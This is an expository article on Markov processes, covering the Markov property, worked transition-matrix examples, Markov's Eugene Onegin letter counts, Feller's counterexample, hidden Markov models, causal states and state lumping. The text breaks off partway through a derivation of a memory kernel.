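# Markov processes and the Markov property: when memoryless transition models remain useful for dependent data

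## What the Markov property says and does not say

A Markov process is a random process whose future depends on its past only through its present state. A simple weather model of this kind gives the probability of rain tomorrow if today is wet and if today is dry, and ignores all earlier days. The Russian mathematician Andrei Andreevich Markov (1856–1922) introduced such models in 1906. *First Links in the Markov Chain* (American Scientist, 2013) describes how they now help researchers find genes in DNA and recognise speech. Google's PageRank algorithm uses a Markov model with a state for every web page.

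Few real sequences satisfy the Markov property exactly. A storm's chance of ending tomorrow may depend on how long it has lasted, and a word in a sentence often depends on words far before it. Whether a Markov model is still useful depends on how much the ignored past would have improved the prediction. Judging this requires knowing exactly what the property means, which is narrower than the word "memoryless" suggests.

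### States and transitions

A stochastic process is a sequence of random quantities $X_0, X_1, X_2, \dots$, one for each moment. The state is the description of the system on which a model conditions its next step: "wet" or "dry", a square on a board, a letter. The process has the Markov property if, for anyone who knows the present state, learning about earlier states does not change the probability of what comes next. In symbols, with the vertical bar standing for "given",

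$$P(X_{t+1}=j \mid X_t=i,\ X_{t-1}=i_{t-1},\dots,X_0=i_0)=P(X_{t+1}=j\mid X_t=i)$$

for every time $t$ and every history that can occur. Markov's own wording was close to this. Basharin, Langville and Naumov, in *The Life and Work of A. A. Markov*, quote the 1906 definition of a "simple chain" as a sequence in which each term is independent of all the earlier ones once one knows the term just before it.

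A Markov chain is a process that has the Markov property and moves in separate steps among a list of states. If the probabilities on the right-hand side are the same at every $t$, the chain is homogeneous, and a single transition matrix $P$ holds them all. Its entry $p_{ij}$ is the probability of going from state $i$ to state $j$, so each row sums to 1. The matrix and a starting distribution together determine the probability of every path, which is the probability of the first state multiplied by the transition probabilities along the way.

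Whether a process has the Markov property depends on how we describe its state. Suppose we draw one ball a day, without replacement, from an urn containing two red balls and one green ball, and the second ball is red. Someone who missed the first draw should give the third ball an even chance of being red, but someone who saw a red ball on the first day knows that the third will be green. The sequence of colours is therefore not a Markov chain, but the sequence of urn contents is, because the balls still in the urn determine the probabilities for the next draw regardless of the order in which the others were drawn.

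### A two-state chain worked through

Take an invented climate in which a wet day follows a wet day with probability 0.6 and follows a dry day with probability 0.2. With "wet" first and "dry" second, the transition matrix is

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

If today is wet, the chance of rain the day after tomorrow is 0.44. This is the sum of the probabilities of two paths, wet–wet–wet (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) and wet–dry–wet (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08). Adding path probabilities this way is the same as multiplying the matrix $P$ by itself, so $P^2$ holds the two-day forecasts, $P^3$ the three-day ones, and so on.

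| Days ahead | Chance of rain if today is wet | Chance of rain if today is dry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.440 | 0.280 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.376 | 0.312 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.350 | 0.325 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.340 | 0.330 | 0.010 |

Both forecasts approach one third. A distribution of one third wet and two thirds dry stays the same from one day to the next, because the share of days that turn from wet to dry (1/3 × 0.4) equals the share that turn from dry to wet (2/3 × 0.2). This is the chain's stationary distribution, usually written $\pi$, and it satisfies $\pi P=\pi$.

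The difference between the forecasts is multiplied by 0.4 each day, which is the difference between the two chances of rain, 0.6 − 0.2. Markov worked out the general rule for two states, which Basharin and colleagues reproduce. Let $p$ be the long-run share of time spent in the first state, $q=1-p$ the share spent in the second, and $\delta$ the probability of staying in the first state minus the probability of entering it from the second. A chain that starts in the first state is there again after $m$ steps with probability $p+q\delta^m$.

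A chain's mixing time measures how long its starting state matters. It is usually defined using total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability under two distributions. *Introduction to Markov Chains*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, defines the mixing time as the first step at which this distance from the stationary distribution, measured from the worst starting state, is at most $1/(2e)$, or about 0.18. In the weather chain, the worst starting state is a wet day. The distance is 0.27 after one day and 0.11 after two, so the mixing time is two days. The threshold is a convention, and a stricter one of 0.01 would give five days.

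The Markov property does not require this number to be small. If wet and dry each gave way to the other with probability 0.01, $\delta$ would rise to 0.98 and the mixing time to 50 days. Shantanam (2010), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Algorithms*, relates slower mixing to a smaller spectral gap, which for two states is $1-|\delta|$. Some chains never mix, and Nikolov draws two of them in *Random Walks and Markov Chains*. One has two groups of states with no passage between them. The other switches groups at every step, so the starting group and whether the number of steps is odd or even determine the present group. Both satisfy the Markov property exactly. Canturk and Breuer (2024), in *On positively divisible non-Markovian processes*, introduce a Markov process as one that "rapidly forgets its past history". This is wrong if read as a remark about speed, because the effect of a chain's first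 state can last forever, provided that the present state carries it.

### Stationarity is a separate matter

The word "stationary" has a second use. A process is stationary if the probability of any pattern of states does not depend on when the pattern starts. The weather chain started on a wet day is a Markov chain but not a stationary process, since the chance of rain over the next three days is 0.6, 0.44 and 0.376. It becomes stationary if the first day is drawn from $\pi$. A chain whose matrix changes with the seasons is not stationary either, but it still has the Markov property as long as tomorrow's chance of rain depends only on the date and today's weather. Markov studied such chains, and Basharin and colleagues report a proof of the central limit theorem for a class of them.

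A process can also be stationary without being Markov. Suppose we have two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and we pick one at random and toss it forever. The process is stationary because the probability of any sequence of tosses is the same whenever we start watching. It is not Markov because the chance of heads depends on more than the latest toss. That chance is 0.82 if we know only that the last toss was heads, but 0.89 if we know the last two were, because the additional head is further evidence that we picked the coin that favours heads.

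### Memoryless is not independent

In the weather chain, a third of all days are wet. If days were independent, a given day and the next would both be wet with probability 1/9, but in the chain this probability is 1/3 × 0.6 = 1/5. Yesterday's weather also helps to predict tomorrow's if today's is unknown. Rain yesterday raises the chance of rain tomorrow from 0.33 to 0.44. Once today's weather is known, yesterday's no longer improves the prediction. Independence is the special case in which all rows of the transition matrix are the same.

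Markov invented chains to settle an argument about whether the law of large numbers requires independence. Under this law, the average of many random quantities settles near a fixed value, as the share of heads does in a long run of coin tosses. Jacob Bernoulli proved the first version, published in 1713, for independent trials, and later proofs kept that assumption. In 1902 the Moscow mathematician Pavel Nekrasov, who had first studied at a theological seminary, claimed that the law requires independence. Seneta, in *Markov, Andrei Andreevich*, specifies that Nekrasov meant independence between every pair of quantities. The claim mattered to theology because it supported an argument for free will. As American Scientist reconstructs the argument, free acts resemble independent events, the law holds only for independent events, and crime statistics obey the law, so the acts behind them must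 be free.

Markov, an atheist who described Nekrasov's work as "an abuse of mathematics", attacked the middle step. The 1906 paper takes a chain with two states, coded 1 and 0, and asks how much the average of $n$ successive values can vary. For independent values the variance of the average is $pq/n$. In a chain started from its stationary distribution, values $k$ steps apart have covariance $pq\delta^k$, which dies away geometrically, so that all the extra terms together add up to no more than a constant factor. For large $n$ the variance of the average is close to

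$$\frac{pq}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

This still goes to zero as $n$ grows. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the average differs from its mean $p$ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the variance divided by $\varepsilon^2$, so the average converges to $p$. Dependence of this kind changes how fast it converges. In the weather chain, the extra factor is 1.4/0.6, or about 2.3, so a thousand days of records give about as precise an estimate of the share of wet days as 430 independent days would.

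The proof works only if the dependence fades. In Nikolov's chain with two separate groups of states, the long-run average can depend on which group the chain started in. But one counterexample was enough to refute Nekrasov, and according to American Scientist it forced a retreat from the claim that the law of large numbers implies free will. The counterexample showed only that stable crime rates are no evidence on whether anyone's acts are free.

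### Twenty thousand letters of *Eugene Onegin*

In January 1913 Markov presented an example from real data to the Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg. He had taken the first 20,000 letters of *Eugene Onegin*, Alexander Pushkin's novel in verse, leaving out spaces and punctuation, and counted 8,638 vowels and 11,362 consonants by hand. Independent letters with those frequencies would have produced about 3,731 pairs of adjacent vowels, but Markov found 1,104. The probability of a vowel was therefore 0.128 after a vowel and 0.663 after a consonant.

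Here $\delta$ is 0.128 − 0.663 = −0.535. The negative sign means that the letters tend to alternate between vowels and consonants, which reduces the variance of an average. The factor $(1+\delta)/(1-\delta)$ is 0.30, so over long stretches the variance of the number of vowels should be less than a third of what it would be for independent letters. Link, in *Traces of the Mouth*, reports that the dispersion of Markov's counts was much smaller than one would expect, which agrees with this prediction in direction.

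These pair counts rule out independence, but they do not establish the Markov property, because a transition matrix can be computed from the pair counts of any sequence. Testing the property requires looking at longer runs, for example to see whether the letter *before* a vowel affects what comes after it. Markov wrote only of trials "which approximately can be regarded as a simple chain". Sabatini's *Markov reads Puškin, again* accurately modelled the vowels and consonants of the same text with a chain of four states, where Markov's had two.

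### The Chapman–Kolmogorov equation and Feller's counterexample

How far can pairs mislead? The answer turns on an equation that every Markov chain satisfies and that some textbook accounts treat as if it defined one. For any process at all, the two-step probability is a sum over what happens in between:

$$P(X_2=k\mid X_0=i)=\sum_j P(X_2=k\mid X_1=j,\,X_0=i)\;P(X_1=j\mid X_0=i).$$

In a Markov chain $X_0$ adds nothing once $X_1$ is there, so one may strike it from the first factor:

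$$P(X_2=k\mid X_0=i)=\sum_j P(X_2=k\mid X_1=j)\;P(X_1=j\mid X_0=i).$$

This is the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. For a homogeneous chain, it means that multiplying the transition matrix by itself gives the two-step forecasts, as in the weather example above. The equation requires only that the two sums be equal, which can happen even when their terms differ. The Markov property requires each term in one sum to equal the matching term in the other.

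Joseph Doob once made this point to William Feller, a fellow founder of modern probability theory. Feller did not believe it at first, but then constructed an example, which Canturk and Breuer work through. It uses nine triples of numbers, the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3 together with (1,1,1), (2,2,2) and (3,3,3). One triple is chosen at random, and its three numbers become the first three steps of the process. Each later block of three steps comes from a new, independent choice among the same nine triples.

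Each number is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. Each pair of values at two given places in a triple appears in exactly one of the nine triples, so any two steps are independent and every entry of every transition matrix is 1/3. The Chapman–Kolmogorov equation holds, since three products of 1/3 × 1/3 add up to 1/3. Yet the first two numbers of a triple determine the third. For example, the third number is 1 if the first two are 1 and 1, and 2 if they are 3 and 1. Given only that the second number is 1, the chance that the third is 2 is 1/3, but given the first number as well, it is either 0 or 1. Looking only at pairs of values, an analyst could not distinguish this process from independent rolls of a fair three-sided die.

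Feller considered such processes pathological. Canturk and Breuer disagree, and construct a family of them by adding memory to an ordinary Markov process. In their example, a city offers three vaccination appointments and lets anyone with at least two doses remove their mask. Suppose that three quarters of the people attend the first appointment, and that the second is attended by half of those who went to the first and half of those who skipped it. People who went to the first appointment attend the third only if they missed the second, so they all get exactly two doses. With the memory at its strongest setting, people who skipped the first appointment do at the third whatever they did at the second. The equation holds, and 87.5% of the city ends up without masks. A Markov chain with the same probabilities for every pair of appointments predicts 68.75%.

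Canturk and Breuer suggest using the variance of average attendance to measure memory. This variance rises from 0.021 to 0.049 as they add memory to their original process. But it depends only on pairs, and the Markov chain that gets the masks wrong has the same mean and variance. A model fitted to pairs can therefore give exact answers to some questions and be off by nearly twenty percentage points on another.

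### Why waiting times must be exponential

A continuous-time Markov chain can change state at any moment instead of once per step. The Markov property then dictates how long it stays in each state. Let $G(t)$ be the probability that a chain which has just entered a state is still there, without a break, a time $t$ later. Suppose it has already stayed for a time $s$. How long it has been there belongs to the past, so it cannot affect what happens next, and in a homogeneous chain the time on the clock does not matter either. The chance of staying a further $t$ is therefore $G(t)$ once more, which gives

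$$G(s+t)=G(s)\,G(t).$$

Apply this repeatedly and $G(2)=G(1)^2$, $G(\tfrac12)=G(1)^{1/2}$, and in general $G(t)=G(1)^t$ for every fraction $t$. Because $G$ can never increase, it has no room to do anything different between the fractions. Write $G(1)$ as $e^{-\lambda}$ and the result is

$$G(t)=e^{-\lambda t},$$

the exponential distribution, whose mean is $1/\lambda$. (If $\lambda$ is zero the chain never leaves.) A state with an average stay of ten minutes lasts at least another ten with probability 0.37, whether the chain entered it a second ago or an hour ago.

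A similar restriction applies to chains that move in steps. A wet spell in the invented climate continues each day with probability 0.6 and lasts 2.5 days on average, and it is as likely to end after its tenth day as after its first. If real wet spells become likelier to break the longer they last, no two-state matrix can reproduce them. When transition rates vary over time, stays need not be exponential, but the chance of leaving a state can depend on the current time but not on the time since arrival. Exponential stays do not prove the Markov property, however, since the next state could still depend on the state before the current one.

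### Measuring dependence in bits

To say *how far* a process departs from the property one needs a unit, and information theory supplies the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The mutual information of two variables is the number of bits that one tells about the other:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The formula compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if the variables were independent. In the weather chain, today and tomorrow are both wet with probability 0.2 (0.111 under independence) and both dry with probability 0.533 (0.444). Wet then dry and dry then wet each have probability 0.133 (0.222). The formula gives 0.113 bits. Tomorrow's weather has an uncertainty of 0.918 bits, and knowing today's weather reduces that by about an eighth. For Markov's letters, the same calculation gives roughly 0.22 bits out of 0.99.

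KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the cost of predicting with the wrong probabilities. Charge a forecaster $-\log_2$ of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever then happened. If the true distribution is $p$ and the forecaster uses $q$, the average extra charge is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Suppose that a forecaster ignores today's weather and always announces a one-in-three chance of rain. After a wet day the true chance is 0.6, and the extra loss is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.333) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.667) = 0.214 bits. Exchanging the true distribution $p$ and the forecast $q$ changes the result to 0.209 bits. If $q$ gives zero probability to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite.

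After a dry day the same forecaster loses only 0.063 bits. Weighted by how often wet and dry days occur, the average loss is 0.113 bits, which is the mutual information between today and tomorrow. Mutual information always equals the average KL divergence from leaving a variable out of a forecast.

Likewise, when a forecaster knows the present state but ignores the past, the average loss is the *conditional* mutual information between the past and the next state given the present one. This is zero at every step exactly when the process has the Markov property. In Feller's process, any two numbers have zero mutual information, but a forecaster who sees only the second number of a triple loses log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, on the third compared with one who has seen the first two.

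## Choosing a state so that the past can be forgotten

The urn in the previous section gave a Markov chain when the state was the urn's contents, but not when the state was the colour just drawn. In *Remarks on Non-Markov Processes*, van Kampen (1998) states as a general rule for physics that whether a phenomenon is Markovian depends on the variables used to describe it.

The whole history so far, $H_t=(X_0,\dots,X_t)$, always works as a state. It contains every earlier history, so the earlier ones add nothing once $H_t is known, and the sequence $H_0,H_1,H_2,\dots$ has the Markov property whatever the process. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) prove in *Computational Mechanics* that no summary of the past leaves less uncertainty about the future than the past itself. They call this the Old Country Lemma, because one would still like to forget as much of the past as possible, and carrying all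 of it is "rather bulky and uncomfortable".

Using the whole history as the state is also useless for estimation. A history gets longer at every step and never recurs, so a single record contains at most one observation for each row of the transition table. The practical question is whether a small state predicts as well as the whole history, or nearly as well.

### Adding what is missing

Suppose that in the invented climate, tomorrow's weather depends on yesterday's as well as today's. The chance of rain is 0.70 after two wet days, 0.45 after a dry day and then a wet one, 0.40 after a wet day and then a dry one, and 0.15 after two dry days. This is a second-order chain. To make it first-order, let the state be the pair (yesterday, today). With the pairs in the order WW, DW, WD, DD, the transition matrix is

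$$\begin{pmatrix}0.70&0&0.30&0\\0.45&0&0.55&0\\0&0.40&0&0.60\\0&0.15&0&0.85\end{pmatrix}.$$

Half the entries are zero because each pair must begin with the second day of the previous pair, so WD can lead only to DW or DD. Otherwise this is an ordinary four-state Markov chain, with a stationary distribution and a mixing time.

Averaged over yesterday's weather, the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.6 if today is wet and 0.2 if it is dry, as in the two-state chain. An analyst who tabulated only pairs of consecutive days would therefore find the two-state chain's matrix and have no reason to doubt it. But after two wet days, that matrix gives a probability of 0.36 that the next two will also be wet, while the true probability is 0.49.

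The same method turns a chain of any order $k$, in which the next observation depends on the latest $k$, into a first-order chain on blocks of $k$ observations. *State variables* applies it to a price that depends on the three most recent prices plus noise. Powell considers it a common mistake to call the latest price the state and the other two the history. All three are the state, since the model needs all three to predict the next price.

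The missing variable can be a velocity instead of an earlier observation. Van Kampen considers a walker on a line who tends to keep going in the same direction. The walker's position alone is not Markov, but the present and previous positions together are. Their difference gives the direction of travel, so one could equally add a velocity to the present position. Physicists describe a particle suspended in a fluid by its position and velocity. They can drop the velocity if collisions are so frequent that it settles almost at once into a distribution that does not depend on how the particle arrived. If the velocity lasts longer, leaving it out causes errors. For example, whether a particle at the top of an energy barrier crosses or falls back depends on how it is moving.

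Sometimes the missing variable is elapsed time. No two-state chain can reproduce wet spells that become more likely to end the longer they last, but using states such as "fourth day of a wet spell" may be enough. Van Kampen gives molecules that stick to a wall and bacteria that reproduce after reaching a certain age as examples of this kind of dependence. Expanding the state to include the time since arrival restores the Markov property but requires a separate state for every possible duration.

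Physicists often model a polymer, a long chain molecule, as a random walk that cannot occupy the same place twice. The walk's next step depends on every place it has been. Van Kampen calls it "irremediably non-Markov", which is too strong if taken literally, because the list of occupied places is a Markov state. But the list grows with every step, and no fixed number of extra variables can replace it.

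### The cost of a longer window

A chain of order $k$ on $m$ symbols needs a probability distribution for each of the $m^k$ possible blocks. Each distribution has $m-1$ free entries, because the last one follows from the requirement that they sum to 1. The number of parameters is therefore

$$m^k(m-1).$$

For English text with 26 letters and a space, $m$ is 27.

| Order | Blocks | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
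| 1 | 27 | 702 |
| 2 | 729 | 18,954 |
| 3 | 19,683 | 511,758 |
| 4 | 531,441 | 13,817,466 |
| 5 | 14,348,907 | 373,071,582 |

A sample of 20,000 letters, the number Markov counted in *Eugene Onegin*, would supply about one letter per parameter at order 2. At order 5, nearly every row of the table would be empty. How long a window the data can support is a statistical question, but simply lengthening the window soon leaves too few letters to estimate the parameters.

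A model needs fewer parameters if it looks further back only where that helps. Suppose that after a 1 no earlier symbol matters, while after a 0 the symbol before it does. The model can then use a context of one symbol in the first case and two in the second. These contexts form a tree. The forecaster starts with the latest symbol and follows the branches back in time until reaching a leaf, which gives the distribution of the next symbol. Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian context trees*, draw such a tree for a fifth-order chain on three symbols. Its 13 leaves have two parameters each, for a total of 26, while the full chain needs 486.

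According to *Stochastic chains with memory of variable length* (2008), Rissanen introduced variable length Markov chains in 1983 for data compression, and Bühlmann and Wyner gave them that name in 1999. These models make very long windows of past symbols feasible. Kontoyiannis and colleagues analysed a recording of nerve impulses with about four million samples, allowing for contexts of up to 1,500 symbols. A full Markov chain of order 1,500 would have $2^{1500}$ parameters even with only two possible symbols.

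A state must contain enough information to predict the next symbol and, together with that symbol, to compute the next state. A context that suffices for the next forecast may meet only the first requirement. For example, suppose that after a 1 no earlier symbols matter, but after a 0 the forecaster must know the two symbols before it. If a 0 follows a 1, the forecaster needs the symbol before the 1, which is lost if only the context "1" was kept.

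### Hidden Markov models and belief states

In a hidden Markov model, an observer cannot see the Markov chain itself, only signals that depend on its current state. Suppose the weather follows the original two-state chain, but we know it only through a sensor that reports rain on 90% of wet days and 20% of dry days. The reports do not form a Markov chain, even though the weather does.

The remedy is to track a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. If $b_t(i)$ is the belief that the hidden state is $i$, and the next observation is $o$, then

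$$b_{t+1}(j)=\frac{P(o\mid j)\sum_i b_t(i)\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{\ell}P(o\mid \ell)\sum_i b_t(i)\,p_{i\ell}}.$$

The sum over $i$ moves the old belief forward by one step of the chain. The factor $P(o\mid j)$ then applies Bayes' rule, giving more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the new beliefs sum to 1.

Before any report, the probability that the day is wet is one third. The sensor then reports rain. The probability of a wet day and a rain report is 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.300, and the probability of a dry day and a rain report is 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.133, so the belief that the day is wet rises to 0.300/0.433 = 0.69. The probability that the next day is wet is therefore 0.69 × 0.6 + 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.48. A rain report on that day would raise this to 0.80, and a report of no rain would lower it to 0.10.

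After two reports of rain, the next report will also be rain with probability 0.57. Given only the latest report, the probability is 0.53. Earlier reports therefore help predict the next one, but the observer's current belief already contains all the information they provide. That belief determines the probability of each possible next report and, together with the report that arrives, determines the next belief. The sequence of beliefs is thus a Markov process, and the observer can discard each report after updating the belief.

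The state is still large in one sense, because the belief can take infinitely many values even when there are only two hidden states. It is a single number in that case, and $n-1$ numbers with $n$ hidden states. The update also depends on having the right transition probabilities and sensor error rates.

### The even process

The even process is a standard example of how differently a window and a belief state can perform. It generates 0s and 1s, always with an even number of 1s between any two 0s. According to *Inferring Pattern and Disorder in Close-Packed Structures from X-ray Diffraction Studies*, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability if the last symbol was a 0 or the sequence ends in an even number of 1s. Otherwise it must be 1.

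Two hidden states are enough for this rule. In state A, the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, and the process emits a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. It stays in A after a 0 and moves to B after a 1. In state B, the number is odd, so the process emits a 1 and returns to A.

Yet no finite-order Markov chain on the symbols themselves can reproduce the process. For any order $k$, a past with exactly $k$ ones after the last 0 and a past with $k+1$ both end in the same $k$ symbols, all 1s. But one of these counts is even and the other odd, and the next symbol is a coin toss after an even count and certainly 1 after an odd count. Crutchfield and Feldman give a more general reason in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*. The process forbids 010, 01110, 0111110 and so on, and no finite-order chain can enforce an infinite list of prohibitions when none follows from the others.

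*Exact Complexity* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Riechers, 2013) derives an exact formula for the uncertainty that remains after a given number of symbols have been observed. With the whole past, 2/3 of a bit per symbol remains, because the process is in state A two thirds of the time and each toss there has one bit of uncertainty. A window of $k$ symbols leaves the following additional uncertainty:

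| Order | Parameters | Chance that the window is all 1s | Extra loss (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.252 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.126 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.008 |

A window fails only when it contains no 0, since any 0 settles whether the count is even. Adding two symbols to the window makes such failures half as common, which also halves the loss. *Inferring Markov Chains*, which fitted chains to simulated data from this source, found that an order of about 10 was needed to come close to the true 2/3 of a bit. A finite chain can therefore be good enough for average prediction, but it will still produce blocks of 1s with an odd length greater than $k$, which the process never does.

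A belief state predicts better than a fixed window of past symbols and requires far less memory. An observer who knows the rule but has seen nothing gives state A a probability of 2/3. Seeing a 1 changes this to 1/2, and seeing another brings it back to 2/3. The probability keeps alternating until the first 0, which proves that the process is in A. From then on, the observer needs to remember only whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. Even if the 0 that revealed the state is a thousand symbols back, far outside any practical window, the observer still knows the current state because they have updated their belief after every symbol.

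### The smallest sufficient state

The even process suggests a general recipe: put two pasts in the same state whenever they give the same predictions. Formally, two pasts $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent if

$$P(\text{future}\mid h)=P(\text{future}\mid h')$$

for every possible future, of any length. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the resulting groups of pasts causal states. The even process has infinitely many pasts but, as *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009) shows, only two groups, those that end in an even number of 1s and those that end in an odd number.

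For stationary processes with discrete values and discrete time, Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states predict as well as the whole past, which follows directly from the definition, and that they form a Markov process. They also prove that the present causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state. This is because two pasts in the same group stay in the same group when the same symbol is added to both. If the longer pasts had different futures, the original pasts would have too. In a context tree, the present context and the next symbol do not always determine the next context.

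Causal states need the least memory of any states that predict this well. If a state combined pasts from two causal states, its forecast would average two different forecasts, which adds uncertainty. Any other states that predict equally well can therefore split causal states but not combine them, except for pasts of probability zero. The memory that optimal prediction requires is the entropy of the causal state, which is 0.918 bits for the even process.

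Belief states usually give the same grouping. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that they match the minimal predictive model unless the hidden model contains redundancy. For instance, if two hidden states behave identically, an observer's belief may shift between them without changing any forecast. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests whether language models track such beliefs or condition only on recent tokens, as an order-$k$ chain would.

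Even the smallest sufficient state may take infinitely many values. *Inferring Markov Chains* studies another source with two hidden states. State A always emits a 1, then stays or moves to B with equal probability. State B is equally likely to emit a 0 and return to A or to emit a 1 and stay. After a 0, the source must be in A. After $n$ further ones in a row, the probability that it is in B is $n/(n+1)$, and the chance that the next symbol is a 0 is half of that: 0, 0.25, 0.33, 0.375 and so on towards 0.5. Every $n$ gives a different forecast, so the source has infinitely many causal states.

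This source is much easier to approximate than the even process, even though it has more causal states than the even process, which has two. A first-order chain loses only about 0.011 bits per symbol, and the even process needs a chain of order 10 to come close to that. This source's successive forecasts soon become so similar that confusing them adds little loss, whereas in the even process confusing odd and even is equally serious however long the block has lasted. The number of causal states needed for perfect prediction is therefore a poor guide to how much an approximate model can leave out.

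### Is the property then empty?

Whether a process is Markov depends on which variables the state includes. Powell quotes the probabilist Erhan Çinlar's remark that, practical considerations aside, "every stochastic process can be made Markovian by enhancing its state space sufficiently". Powell himself defines the state as all the information needed to model the system from now on, which makes every system Markovian by construction. Under this definition, a modeller who has to consult the history has left something out of the state. Van Kampen, by contrast, writes that non-Markov is the rule and Markov the exception. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Van Kampen takes the variables as given and asks whether they suffice, while Powell adds variables until they do.

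The objection is right that saying *some* state makes a process Markov rules nothing out. But observations can refute the claim that a *particular* state does so. Longer weather records would refute it for "today's weather" in the second-order climate, and no window of fixed length is enough to make the even process Markov. The smallest number of values a sufficient state can take is also determined by the process, not the modeller. It is one for independent coin tosses and two for the even process.

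A modeller may also know what belongs in the state but be unable to observe it. In Powell's example, an electrical transformer ages with each voltage surge, but nobody can observe the surges or the wear. The modeller has to replace the missing quantity with a probability distribution, which is again a belief state. If the assumed rate of wear is wrong, old maintenance records may still improve the forecast, and the supposed state is no longer sufficient.

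Whether a state is sufficient also depends on the question. A traveller who wants to minimise the total cost of a route through a network can plan the rest of the journey from the present location alone. Powell discusses a variant, from Martin Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes, in which the traveller wants to minimise the second-highest cost on the route. The usual step-by-step method then fails if the state is only the location, because the best way onward depends on the costs already paid. It works if the state also includes the two highest costs so far.

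## How merging states creates memory and a longer time step can remove it

Adding variables to a state can restore the Markov property, but modellers usually have to reduce detail instead. A simulated protein in water has many thousands of atomic coordinates, while a readable model of its folding may have a dozen states. Building such a model requires merging several states into one, which is called lumping. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that lumping typically destroys the Markov property even when the detailed process has it.

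### When merged states stay Markov

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the exact condition under which it survives, which *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates. Divide the states of a chain into groups $Y_1,\dots,Y_r$. The sequence of groups is a Markov chain, whatever the starting distribution, if and only if all states in a group have the same total probability of moving into each group:

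$$\sum_{k\in Y_j}p_{xk}=\sum_{k\in Y_j}p_{x'k}\qquad\text{for all }x,x'\in Y_i\text{ and all }i,j.$$

These shared totals are the transition probabilities of the merged chain.

Kemeny and Snell's example is the weather in the Land of Oz, which is sunny, rainy or snowy. The chance of sun the next day is 1/4 after either rain or snow, so those two states can merge into "bad weather", and the chance of sun stays 1/4 however long the bad weather has lasted. Sun and rain cannot merge, because the chance of snow the next day is 1/2 after sun but 1/4 after rain.

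A weaker condition is enough to make the merged sequence Markov for particular starting distributions. Suppose a chain leaves state B for A with probability 0.5 and leaves C for A with probability 0.1. Whenever it enters or remains in the group {B, C}, it picks B or C by tossing a fair coin. B and C fail Kemeny and Snell's condition, but the past sequence of groups doesn't help predict the latest toss, so the chance of leaving the group is always 0.3 and the merged sequence is Markov. If the chain instead always starts in B, the chance is 0.5 at the first step and 0.3 afterwards. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) uses the term weak lumping for a merged sequence that is Markov from a given start, and strong lumping for Kemeny and Snell's case.

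Merging therefore creates memory only if the position within a group affects what happens next *and* the past holds evidence about that position.

### A three-state cycle

Merging states creates memory in a chain that always moves from A to B to C and back to A, if an observer cannot tell A from B and records both as M. The record reads M, M, C, M, M, C and so on. When the current symbol is M, the next one depends on the symbol before it. If that was C, the chain is in A and the next symbol is M, but if it was M, the chain is in B and the next symbol is C. Recording only every third step removes this memory, because the chain returns to the same state every three steps.

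An analyst who counts pairs finds that M leads to M half the time and to C half the time, while C always leads to M. The fitted first-order chain spends two thirds of its time in M and returns to C after three steps on average. Both figures are correct, and not by luck. Pair counts determine the share of time in each state, and a result called Kac's lemma says that a state's mean return time is one divided by its share. The distribution of return times has no such protection:

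| Steps until C returns | True probability | First-order fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0.125 |

This model becomes Markov if its state is the last two symbols, because the pair M, M is always followed by C, and the pair C, M is always followed by M. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) gives the general condition for a merged chain to have order $k$, which is 2 here.

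Random waits make the memory longer. Let the chain move to the next state with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise stay put. If the observer has seen M for $n$ steps since the chain entered A, the chance that it has reached B is $n/(n+9)$. The chance of leaving M therefore starts at zero and keeps rising towards 0.1, so no window of fixed length is enough to predict it exactly. A first-order fit sets it at 0.05 throughout. The average stay of 20 steps is again right, but 23% of stays in the fitted model end within five steps, compared with 8% in the true process, and 4.6% last beyond 60 steps, compared with 1.4%.

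### How a hidden variable becomes a memory kernel

The same thing happens to equations of motion. Suppose that a visible quantity $x$ and a hidden quantity $y$ influence each other by exact rules:

$$x_{t+1}=ax_t+by_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=cx_t+dy_t.$$

Someone who knows both values needs no history. Someone who sees only $x$ can still eliminate $y$, by applying the second rule repeatedly until only $y_0$ and past values of $x$ remain, and substituting the result into the first:

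$$x_{t+1}=ax_t+\sum_{m=1}^{t}bc\,d^{\,m-1}\,x_{t-m}+b\,d^{\,t}y_0.$$

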